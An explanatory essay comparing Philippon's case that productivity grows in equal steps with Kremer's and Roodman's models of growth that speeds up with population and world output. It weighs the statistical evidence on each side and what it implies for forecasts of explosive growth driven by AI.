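# Additive and hyperbolic growth: Philippon, Kremer and Roodman on the long-run record and what it implies for AI

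## Three shapes of growth and the terms needed to compare them

Economists disagree about the shape of long-run growth. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that productivity rises in roughly equal steps, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) look at many thousands of years and find that percentage growth rates rise with the size of the human population or economy. If this pattern continued, the rates would rise without limit.

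Forecasts of very fast growth from artificial intelligence often rely on the work of Kremer and Roodman, so their disagreement with Philippon affects how seriously to take those forecasts. But Philippon studies productivity, Kremer studies population, and Roodman mainly studies the value of everything the world produces. One of these can grow in a straight line while another curves steeply upward.

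### Productivity, income, population and world output

Philippon starts from a standard production function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour, usually in hours. The exponent α is the weight of capital, which Philippon sets at 0.3 in his US forecasts. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians don't observe A directly, so they measure the other quantities and take A as what is left. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%. The inputs account for 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 percentage points, and the remaining 1.4 points count as TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology, better management and errors in measuring the inputs. An economist who counts a better-educated worker as more labour will report less TFP growth from education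 than one who counts only hours.

Output per hour follows a different curve from TFP, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In the usual model of saving and investment, output per hour ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or A to the power of about 1.43 when α is 0.3. So when A grows linearly, output per hour curves upwards. If A starts at 1 and gains 0.025 every year, output per hour, also starting at 1, gains about 0.036 in the first year and about 0.046 in the thirty-first, while its growth rate falls from about 3.6% to about 2%. This is why Philippon can predict that living standards will rise by ever larger amounts while their growth rates tend to zero. Output per person behaves the same way as long as hours worked per person stay steady.

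Gross world product, or GWP, is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It equals the number of people times their average income (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's technical paper, begins its series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, which makes a GWP of $1.6 billion. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so most GWP growth came from population growth. Since then the two growth rates have diverged. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote, while GWP growth slowed much less.

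When population and income per person rise together, GWP can grow faster than either. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, a 2012 paper, reports that GWP rose roughly with the square of population between 1 CE and 1973, so output quadrupled when population doubled. The fit is almost perfect (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is exact), but two series that both rise steeply tend to fit each other well, so the statistic is weak evidence about causes. In the model, output per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population, and multiplying it by population gives output that grows with the square of population.

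World averages also combine growth at the technological frontier (the countries with the most advanced production methods) with catch-up growth in poorer countries. Davidson notes that GWP growth rose between 1900 and 1960 because more countries were catching up, while output per person in the frontier countries grew at a fairly constant rate.

### One starting point, three paths

The derivative dA/dt is the amount that a quantity A gains per year. Under additive growth, which many authors call linear, the gain is constant, so dA/dt = b. The percentage rate is b/A, which falls as A rises. Under exponential growth, the gain is proportional to A, so dA/dt = g·A and the percentage rate stays at g. Under hyperbolic growth, the gain rises more than in proportion to A, fast enough for A to reach infinity at a finite date. A simple case is dA/dt = s·A², where the percentage rate is s·A and doubles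 whenever A does.

All three paths start at A = 1 and initially grow at 2.5% a year, so b, g and s are each 0.025. The table gives the level in each year, with the annual growth rate at that moment in brackets.

| Year | Additive | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2.5%) | 1.00 (2.5%) | 1.00 (2.5%) |
| 10 | 1.25 (2.0%) | 1.28 (2.5%) | 1.33 (3.3%) |
| 20 | 1.50 (1.7%) | 1.65 (2.5%) | 2.00 (5%) |
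| 30 | 1.75 (1.4%) | 2.12 (2.5%) | 4.00 (10%) |
| 39 | 1.98 (1.3%) | 2.65 (2.5%) | 40.00 (100%) |
| 40 | 2.00 (1.25%) | 2.72 (2.5%) | infinite |

The hyperbolic path takes 20 years to go from 1 to 2, 10 more to reach 4, and 5 more to reach 8, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to 40 years, so the path doubles infinitely many times before year 40.

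Roodman uses a more general equation, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), which he takes from a 1960 article on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. Here y is whatever is growing, and B measures how strongly its growth rate responds to its size. If y starts at 1 and B is above zero, y becomes infinite in year 1/(s·B). In the example, B = 1 and s = 0.025, so this happens in year 40; cutting B to 0.5 moves the date to year 80. But Roodman points out that population and technology can both grow ever faster without becoming infinite at any date, as in a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee where growth rates depend on their logarithms. Roodman does not expect the real economy's output to become infinite either. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies under the conditions it describes.

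The additive and exponential paths are much harder to tell apart. After ten years they stand at 1.25 and 1.28, a gap of less than 3%, which year-to-year noise can easily hide. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) estimates how long an observer would have to wait to distinguish them. For small values of g·t, the gap between the two paths is about (g·t)²/2. Setting this gap equal to n standard deviations of noise, each of size σ, gives a waiting time of √(2nσ)/g. With growth of 2%, noise of 1% and a required gap of two standard deviations, the wait is ten years, or about twelve if the noise grows with the level of TFP. Both figures assume that the observer already knows the initial growth rate. Someone who has to estimate it from the same noisy data will need longer.

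### Ideas and the research equation

Why A follows one path rather than another depends on where technology comes from. Growth theorists usually begin with the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not reduce anyone else's. Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, says this sets ideas apart from nearly all other economic goods. Only one workshop can use a particular drill bit at a time, but every workshop in the world can use the same drilling technique at once. Roodman illustrates this with Thomas Jefferson's image of a candle that lights another and burns no less brightly.

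In the production function, doubling K and L doubles Y, because the exponents α and 1−α sum to one. A second identical factory needs its own machines and workers, but nobody has to invent the product again. If A doubles too, Y quadruples. Economists call this increasing returns, and it makes a discovery more valuable in a larger economy. Kremer adds that a larger population speeds up technological change.

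The research equation describes how fast new technology arrives:

dA/dt = γ·R^λ·A^φ

R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and γ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much output rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If λ is lower, output rises by less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The values of these constants are not settled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in setting λ to 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by about 1.7. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which is about AI software, uses 1.40, so the same doubling multiplies output by about 2.6.

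Of the exponents, φ (phi) matters most for the shape of growth. It measures how far existing technology helps or hinders the next advance. In Philippon's example, a microscope helps researchers find a new molecule that improves people's health. The earlier invention helps produce the later one, but the benefit is limited. He argues that exponential growth would require the new molecules to lead to better microscopes, which would help researchers find more molecules, and so on.

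With constant research input, φ = 0 gives the additive path in the table, φ = 1 the exponential path and φ = 2 the hyperbolic one. With any φ above 1, technology reaches infinity at a finite date. When φ is between 0 and 1, technology eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−φ)), a result that *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes in its treatment of knowledge. For example, if φ = 0.5, technology grows with the square of time, so the yearly steps get larger while the percentage rate falls. When φ is below 0, each advance makes the next one harder, and the steps shrink.

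Notation varies, which makes estimates harder to compare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* use β for 1 − φ, so a β of 1 corresponds to φ = 0. Roodman writes the exponent on A as 1 + φ, so his φ of −0.5 corresponds to φ = 0.5 here.

All of this assumes constant research input, but research input has grown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the average growth of research effort at 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. With λ at 3/4, R^λ would then have grown by about 3.2% a year and doubled roughly every 21 or 22 years. If φ were zero, the yearly steps in TFP should have doubled just as often. Equal steps over the same period would require a φ below zero. Philippon accepts that a growing number of researchers can overturn the additive prediction, but he regards this as a problem for all growth models, not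 just his.

Jones and colleagues nonetheless infer from the path of TFP that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. That follows only if total research input, R, has been roughly steady. They argue that R is hard to measure because formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity, but that difficulty is not evidence that R has been steady.

Exponential growth does not require φ = 1 either. If φ is below 1 and research input grows at a constant rate n, technology growth settles at λ·n/(1−φ). Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds his account of modern growth on this kind of relation, with long-run growth equal to the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 3/4, β = 2.4 (so φ = −1.4) and research growth of about 4%, which gives technology growth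 of 1.25% a year.

Growth can be hyperbolic even with φ below 1 if technology raises research input. Better farming once fed more people, who came up with more ideas, and better AI software might run more automated researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the research equation becomes dA/dt = c·A^(λ+φ), where c is a constant, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ + φ exceeds 1, as it does when φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* derives the same condition for fully automated AI research, in the form λ > β.

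### What counts as explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) of at least 30% a year. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years; at 30% it would double every two to three. Over a decade, the economy grows by about a third at 3% a year and becomes nearly fourteen times as large at 30%. Davidson illustrates the pace with electrification, which took from 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

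Explosive growth is defined by its speed, not by the shape of the curve. An economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would be both explosive and exponential. A hyperbolic path can have ordinary growth rates for most of its length. The one in the table passes 30% a year only when A reaches 12, a little over three years before A becomes infinite.

The definition also concerns GWP, not TFP. If capital and labour both grow by 30% a year, output in the production function also grows by 30% a year, even with no change in A. Human populations cannot grow that fast. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on AI systems that could replace human workers in most jobs and multiply as fast as people could build and run them.

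## Philippon's case that productivity grows in equal steps

Most of Philippon's evidence comes from testing whether straight lines or exponential curves forecast productivity better. He takes annual TFP estimates for the United States and 22 other countries from Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat, whose series start in 1890 and measure labour as total hours worked. He also uses John Fernald's series for American business, which starts in 1947. Fernald adjusts for idle capacity and removes the effect of schooling from TFP, but Philippon adds the schooling effect back. For Britain between 1600 and 1914 he has only income per person, which he converts into a rough substitute for TFP.

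### Forecasting from 1983

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have data on US TFP since 1947. Daniela fits a straight line to it and George fits an exponential curve. Both fit the past about equally well, so Philippon compares their predictions for 1984 to 2019. Daniela's line stays close to actual TFP, while George's curve climbs well above it, so George has to explain a productivity slowdown.

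With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the Bergeaud series gains about 0.0245 a year over the whole period, and Fernald's gains about 0.0276 when schooling is added back. Fernald's headline growth rate fell from around 2% in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010. Philippon argues that economists see a slowdown only because they expected TFP to grow by a constant percentage.

A single split of the data could favour one model by chance, so Philippon repeats the test year by year from 1900, updating each model's trend about as fast as a 20-year moving average would. Ten years ahead, the additive forecasts of US TFP miss by 8.6% of its average level and the exponential forecasts by 10.7%. Twenty years ahead, the misses are 14.5% and 20.9%. In Philippon's summary, the exponential errors are 25% to 40% larger than the additive ones for the United States and 30% to 60% larger across the 23 countries.

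The international results are weaker evidence than they look. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 along a nearly straight line. But a commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a blog post about the 2022 paper, points out that poor countries grow quickly while they catch up and slow down as they approach the frontier. This would tend to produce a straight line in Taiwan regardless of how productivity grew at the frontier.

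The steps did not stay equal in every country either. In units of the US level in 1947, the euro area gained 0.037 a year up to 1990 and 0.016 a year afterwards, while Japan's step fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American, Danish and Swedish steps held steady or rose a little. Philippon counts this in the additive model's favour, because it distinguishes the countries that really slowed, whereas every rich country falls short of an exponential benchmark.

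In a 2023 draft, Philippon checks how often the additive model would forecast better than the exponential one by chance. He simulates 5,000 histories of 73 years of exponential growth, with the post-war US average of 1.36% a year and the same volatility. The additive model forecasts better in about a quarter of them. Its advantage is as large as in the real data, roughly 1.5 percentage points, in only 2% of all the histories and 4% of those in which growth happened to slow. The simulations hold the underlying growth rate fixed, so they do not cover exponential growth at a rate that drifts over the decades.

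### Starting from a 90% bet on exponential growth

In their February 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, let the trend drift in both models. For each year from 1890 on, except the war years 1942–1946, they estimate the current step or growth rate using only data up to that year. They then compute each model's probability distribution for TFP ten years later and score the model by the probability it gave to the actual value. They start with a 90% probability on the exponential model and update it using the scores.

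The weight on the additive model stays near its initial 10% until about the 1970s, then climbs to nearly 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The shift came late because TFP grew so slowly before the First World War that a line and a curve barely differed, and because a jump in the 1930s looked like acceleration. When Jones and colleagues use only the years 1909 to 1949, the period Robert Solow had data for in his 1957 study of productivity, the weight hardly moves from 10%.

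Successive ten-year forecasts overlap, so one surprising decade affects many scores. Jones and colleagues also warn that noisy data can easily produce a score gap equivalent to odds of 20 to 1. They therefore count only a quarter of the accumulated difference, and the additive model still scores better. A simpler comparison uses only the central forecasts and ignores the predicted probabilities. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the mean squared error is 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the exponential one, so typical errors are about 0.26 and 0.40.

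A weight near 100% means only that the additive model beat this one rival. Jones and colleagues concede that they could not reject models with "weaker convexity", paths that curve upwards more gently than an exponential. With constant research input, any φ between 0 and 1 gives such a path, and a φ slightly above zero would be very hard to tell from zero. Their inference that φ is close to zero therefore rests on a test that compared values of roughly 0 and 1. In the abstract of a later 2026 version, Jones and colleagues call US growth "conditionally additive", so the expected next step depends on the current trend, not on the level of TFP.

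The additive model also forecasts better in almost all of the 23 countries. The evidence from China, which comes from another dataset, is inconclusive because TFP there stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly.

Jones and colleagues then look at professional forecasts. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have predicted ten-year growth in output per hour since 1992, and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers has published projections nearly every year since 1983. Converted into TFP, the survey's forecasts match the additive model with a probability near one. The Council's projections also match it, until a run of optimistic ones between 2017 and 2021. Where the survey's forecasts and the additive model differ, the model has usually been closer to the outcome.

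This evidence is less independent than it sounds because the forecasters had seen the same productivity data. Also, anyone who believes in exponential growth but keeps lowering the expected rate will produce forecasts that look additive. Philippon made this last point in 2022, though he took it as proof that the exponential benchmark is useless.

### Does the result depend on how the errors behave?

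The standard deviation of annual US TFP growth fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it, while the standard deviation of the absolute changes fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. An additive model with shocks of constant size matches this pattern. An exponential model usually does not, because it assumes that shocks grow in proportion to TFP, so that a typical shock doubles in absolute size when TFP doubles. The additive model could therefore outperform the exponential one because it describes the noise well, even if it has the trend wrong.

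A critic made this case in *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. For US TFP since 1954, the critic found a ratio of about 50 in favour of additive growth. When the critic added a term to both models to let volatility decline over time, the ratio fell to about 1.56. Someone who began at even odds would then give the additive model a 61% chance.

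Jones and colleagues do not mention the post, but one of their robustness tests is relevant to it. They allow the volatility of each model's shocks to change three times between 1890 and 2022, and the weight on the additive model still ends near 100%. The additive model also has lower mean squared errors, which do not depend on the assumed size of the shocks. The result does not come from measuring errors in absolute terms, which gives recent decades more weight. In Philippon's 2023 draft, the additive model also predicts post-war data better when errors are measured in logarithms, with a typical ten-year error of about 4.5%, against 5.9% for the exponential model.

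These results don't quite settle the matter. The critic scored predictions one year ahead and used only post-war data, while Jones and colleagues score longer forecasts on a record that begins in 1890. The horizon also matters in Philippon's 2023 draft, where his Bayesian test decisively favors the additive model at every horizon except one year. A line and a curve differ very little over a year, so longer forecasts are better for detecting curvature. But they also leave fewer separate periods to test, and the post-war record contains only about seven non-overlapping decades.

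### Rising incomes, falling growth rates

Output per hour curves upwards even when TFP rises in equal steps, because firms respond to higher productivity by adding capital until its return falls back to its cost. To test this, Philippon fits one straight line to TFP and another to a measure of capital per hour, both for 1947–1983, and multiplies the two together in the right proportions. The result tracks output per hour up to 2019, whereas an exponential curve fitted directly to output per hour overshoots. By around 2010, a full-time worker's annual output was rising by about $1,560 each year.

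The two models' forecasts diverge more as the horizon lengthens. With population held constant, the exponential model predicts that US output in 2060 will be twice its 2020 level, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times. The additive model predicts 1.59 times, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76.

Interest rates fall along the additive path. In the standard model of saving, people who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of their future income now, so it takes a high interest rate to persuade them to save. The rate equals a constant for impatience plus a multiple of consumption growth. With a multiple of 2, Philippon's benchmark in the 2023 draft, consumption growth of 2% adds four percentage points to the interest rate and growth of 1% adds two. As growth falls toward zero, the interest rate falls toward the impatience constant.

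The prediction that living standards will rise by ever larger amounts depends on how economists account for education. If technology multiplies only labour, and the labour measure already includes schooling, a straight line describes US technology just as well. Philippon sees no clear statistical reason to prefer one version to the other. But in the labour-only version, output per hour rises by roughly constant amounts once education stops improving. He accepts that the educational gains of the twentieth century may be impossible to repeat, as may the gains from opening skilled jobs to women and Black men.

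Philippon cites a 2021 critique by Alexey Guzey and colleagues for its observation that many productivity series, including US TFP, do not look exponential. Guzey and colleagues also argue that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. TFP is a residual, and it can grow linearly while particular technologies improve much faster. Philippon thinks the number of transistors on a chip has grown faster than linearly, though probably slower than exponentially after accounting for the growing research effort. In services, he finds exponential growth hard to imagine "short of a true AI revolution".

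### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

No single straight line fits several centuries of productivity data. A line through US TFP since the 1930s, extended backwards, would reach zero within a few decades. Philippon therefore joins several lines, with a steeper slope after each break, and links the breaks to general-purpose technologies.

The US break is the best documented. A formal test finds one change in the size of the yearly step since 1890 and dates it to 1933, though Philippon treats the date as a range from the late 1920s to the Second World War. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the yearly step rises from 0.017 to 0.057. He attributes the increase to the large-scale use of electric power and the internal combustion engine, decades after their invention.

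For earlier centuries Philippon uses British income per person, raised to the power of 2/3 to remove the contribution of capital. This works only if hours per person and capital's share of income stayed constant. He calls these assumptions "heroic", and historians have found that hours rose after 1770. On this measure productivity is flat until 1650, then rises in small equal steps until 1830 and in steps about four times as large until the First World War. Growth was so slow for most of this period that additive and exponential forecasts have similar errors. The British data therefore provide the break dates but little evidence that growth between them was additive.

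The table gives the new step after each break as a percentage of the TFP level at the time. The 2022 figures use US data from 1890 onward, while the 2023 draft keeps the British series until 1930 and then uses US data.

| Break | New step, 2022 paper | New step, 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 1830 | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| 1930 | 3.26% | 4.4% |

All of these breaks are much clearer in hindsight. Philippon reckons that a forecaster with the same British data would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850. The American break took about as long to recognise. When Jones and colleagues estimate the US step using only the data available at each date, it reaches its new level around 1950.

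Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, check the British dates using different evidence, English wages and population from 1250 onwards. When the Black Death killed much of the population, labour became scarce and wages rose, which shows how wages respond to population when productivity is unchanged. They treat wage movements that population cannot explain as changes in productivity. They find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

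Bouscasse and colleagues find that growth most likely began in 1600, half a century before Philippon's date, and they give a break after 1650 a low probability. Both accounts have growth beginning well before the Industrial Revolution. The later break is harder to compare, because Bouscasse and colleagues assume a break in 1810 and estimate only its size. Steam power made land less important to production, and they would find a much larger jump if they did not allow for this. Philippon does not adjust his proxy for the change, so the growth it implies just after 1830, about 8% a decade, may overstate the break.

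Their figures also give some reason to doubt that productivity grew in equal steps before 1800. Equal steps would have made the percentage growth rate fall over time, but in the simplest version of their model it rises slightly, from 3.2% a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.5% in 1680–1810. This is weak evidence at most, because they were not testing for additive growth and these estimates leave out capital.

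A more general complaint is that straight lines with enough breaks will fit almost anything. The critic in *Report likelihood ratios* counts 11 adjustable numbers in Philippon's long-run model (three dates, four slopes and four levels of volatility), against two in a plain exponential. The commenter on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* simulated 133 years of exponential growth and found that a line with a single break consistently fitted it better than an exponential curve did.

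Jones and colleagues have a good answer for the United States. In one test they give both models two breaks at dates estimated from the data, and in another they give the exponential model two and the additive model only one. The additive model does better in both tests. Nobody has published a comparable defence of the British series. When the critic gave an exponential model breaks at Philippon's own dates, it fitted better by a factor of 3,742, but the critic distrusts this figure because the software had trouble fitting the model.

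### A model with occasional jumps

Philippon combines the steps and the breaks in a hybrid model:

E[change in A] = (1 − p)·b + p·ξ·A

The left side is the expected change in TFP over the next year, b is the current step, and p is the chance that a new general-purpose technology arrives. If one does, the step resets to a share ξ (xi) of the current level of TFP, and the formula uses the average of ξ. Growth is additive if p is 0 and exponential if p is 1, because with p at 1 the step is always proportional to the level. Philippon reads the historical record as implying a p between 0.5% and 1% a year, or one break every 100 to 200 years.

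A chance that small hardly affects forecasts for the next few years. In 2020 US TFP was about 3 on the scale where 1947 is 1, and the yearly step was 0.027. With p at 1% and ξ at 1.5%, roughly the average of the three breaks in the 2022 paper, the expected next step is still 0.027 to three decimal places. But if p and the average ξ never changed, the jumps would dominate over many centuries, and expected TFP would eventually grow exponentially, at between 0.6% and 0.8% a year.

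Philippon supports the additive part of the model with a thought experiment. Suppose the American jump of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour would be double, which he finds wildly implausible. Under additive growth, TFP would be 10% higher and output about 15%. The argument works against a φ of 1 but is much weaker against values between 0 and 1, where the proportional benefit of a head start fades with time.

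He leaves open whether the larger step after each jump is permanent or shrinks as a technology's influence wears off. He speculates that the weak productivity growth of the late 1970s reflected the fading of electrification, and that the recovery in the late 1980s reflected the arrival of information technology.

The hybrid model also does not explain why growth sped up over the long run. *Is growth linear, not exponential?* raises this objection, arguing that the historical record seems to require breaks that become larger and more frequent, while Philippon's arrive at random with a fixed probability. His three breaks are 180 and then 100 years apart, and each new step is a larger share of TFP than the last, but three breaks are too few to rule out chance.

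## Kremer's and Roodman's case that growth speeds up with size

In Philippon's hybrid model, the jumps that make productivity grow faster arrive at random. Kremer and Roodman both attribute faster growth to size, a cause that operates all the time. A larger population or economy produces more new ideas, and those ideas allow it to grow faster.

### From people to ideas and back

Kremer's simplest model has three steps. First, technology limits population. On a fixed amount of land, output is A·P^(1−τ), where A is the level of technology, P is population and τ (tau) is the weight of land in production. Income per person is A/P^τ, which falls as more people share the same land. Kremer assumes population rises when income per person is above a certain level, falls when it is below that level, and adjusts at once. Better technology therefore increases population and leaves income per person unchanged,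 and population grows at the growth rate of technology divided by τ. If τ is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Second, more people produce more ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population, and everyone can use the invention. Technology then grows at the rate γ·P. This is the research equation with population as the research input and λ and φ both equal to 1.

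Third, the two relations combine:

growth rate of population = (γ/τ)·P

A population twice as large has twice the growth rate, so the path is hyperbolic. Ideas cross borders, so this applies to the world as a whole and not to single countries. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but is richer because it can use inventions from elsewhere.

Kremer also considers other values of λ and φ, with population's growth rate proportional to P raised to the power λ − τ·(1 − φ). Growth would therefore still speed up with size if each invention added only a constant absolute amount to technology. He rules out a φ above 1 because technology would then have accelerated even without population growth, and growth rates did not rise enough in the twentieth century for that. To match both the distant past and modern growth rates, he needs a φ of about 0.4 and a λ of about 1.2.

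### A million years of population

Kremer tests the model on 38 estimates of world population between 1,000,000 BCE and 1990, which give 37 growth rates. Each additional billion people is associated with an increase of 0.524 percentage points in annual population growth, with a standard error of 0.026 and an R² of 0.92. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires.

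The R² overstates how well the line fits the distant past. Early growth rates were so close to zero that the line can be wrong about them by a factor of ten with little effect on the R². When Kremer gives longer intervals more weight, the R² falls to 0.62, though the coefficient barely changes. Some long periods also had larger populations but slower growth than earlier ones. In his figures, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, but by only 0.04% a year in the first millennium CE, when there were more people throughout.

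Kremer answers by looking at longer periods, over which the effects of wars and plagues average out. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. This is good evidence that growth sped up long before the Industrial Revolution, but weaker evidence that the growth rate rose in proportion to population, because average population was more than ten times larger in the third period than in the second, while the growth rate only doubled.

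Kremer's other test uses regions that had no contact with one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If population drives technology, regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers who had boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither, and could not make fire. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The five regions' order by technology matches their order by land area, which would happen by chance one time in 120.

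Five cases cannot separate the effect of population from other advantages of a large landmass, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the five cases better than their population densities. When Kremer sets it to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, against an estimated 0.36. This fit also requires population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as it does in his regression. He suggests that errors in the population figure for 10,000 BCE explain part of the gap.

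### Why Kremer does not forecast an explosion

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer assumes they were joking. Population growth peaked in 1968.

Kremer's full model accounts for that peak. In it, population takes time to respond to income, and birth rates fall once incomes are high enough. While technology improves slowly, population nearly keeps up and people become only a little richer. As technology speeds up, population falls behind and incomes rise faster, until birth rates fall and population growth slows. The slowdown was visible by the end of Kremer's data. His regression line implies population growth of about 2.3% a year in the 1980s, but the actual rate was 1.8%.

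A commenter on Roodman's 2020 post argues that this should have settled the matter. The model stopped working when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, and Kremer adjusted it accordingly. Roodman continues the argument using gross world product (GWP), which he considers a better measure of the world's capacity to innovate than population is.

### World output with random shocks

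Roodman's GWP series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He fits this equation to it:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) produces the hyperbolic growth, and δ·Y allows for steady decay, which Roodman estimates to be close to zero. The last term represents luck. At every moment, dW gives GWP a small random push up or down, and σ sets the typical size of the push. Each push changes Y, which changes the growth rate, so the effects of luck build up over time, as when inventing the wheel a thousand years early makes later developments happen sooner.

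Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold.

He then uses the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories from 10,000 BCE onwards. Of the 20 he plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations. The median explosion year is 1527 for histories that start in 10,000 BCE, and 2047 for those that start from actual GWP in 2019. Roodman puts a 95% range of ±16 years around 2047. This range assumes the equation is right and reflects only how precisely the data determine the median.

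In Roodman's model, the chance that an explosion never happens, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that including randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

The version Roodman posted in May 2026 keeps the date June 2020 on its title page, and its data still end in 2019, so the median year is unchanged. The chance that a history starting in 10,000 BCE never explodes is now 1.6 in 10 billion, down from 1 in 100 million in his 2020 summary. The framing has changed more. In the 2020 abstract, he asked whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-offs or part of a continuing process. In the 2026 abstract, he uses the long-run record to challenge the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

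### Too low for 1820, too high since 1960

Roodman tests the equation by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all low, and in the 2026 version Roodman dates the start of the shortfall to 1960. If the equation were right, the high and low values would not cluster like this. He concludes that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the equation predicts.

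With Roodman's estimates, the equation gives a trend growth rate of about 7% for 2019 and a typical annual shock of about 10% of GWP. But GWP grew by about 3% that year, and its annual growth stayed between roughly −1% and 6% from 2000 to 2019. Roodman warns that the equation may misjudge the size of shocks, because he chose the form of the random term to keep the mathematics solvable.

Davidson also points out that the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%. The model calculates growth from the level of GWP, without separately using the economy's recent growth rate. Its forecasts are much too early because, in the model, the slowest part of the acceleration is already over. Without adjustment, its median date for reaching 30% growth is 2043. When Davidson starts the model from 3.5% growth, about the average of the previous 20 years, the date moves to around 2075. Starting from 2%, the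 recent rate in the richest economies, moves it to 2110 or later.

Davidson also objects that Roodman's approach assumes output still limits population, so that producing more leads to more people. That stopped being true around 1880, when birth rates began to fall as incomes rose, though AI could in principle take the place of the extra people. Roodman had already noted in his 2020 post that earlier slowdowns in growth ended in bursts of innovation, but he accepted that it is hard to know whether the current slowdown is permanent.

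### Reinvestment, explosion and collapse

Roodman also builds a model with several inputs, to show that the acceleration follows from fairly standard economics. Suppose that one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs, and increasing returns raise output to 4. Reinvestment is then four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36. By the same rule, output grows 49-fold in the next generation.

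Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by letting technology and labour grow at fixed rates that do not depend on output. Roodman objects that Solow assumes steady growth instead of explaining it. If every input depends on output, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either decays or explodes. In Roodman's main example, a tiny difference in starting inputs decides the outcome. Two simulated economies begin with the same population, but one has 0.03117 units of each of the other inputs and the other has 0.03107. The first barely grows for a long time and then explodes around 1800, while the second never escapes poverty.

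Explosion is possible even when ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman uses an exponent to describe how the yield of research spending changes as technology advances. Growth in his example is explosive unless this exponent is below −9, and US data for 1930–2015 suggest about −3. His fit to gross world product since 10,000 BCE implies 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. That is close to zero, the value at which a given amount of spending buys the same absolute gain in technology at any stage.

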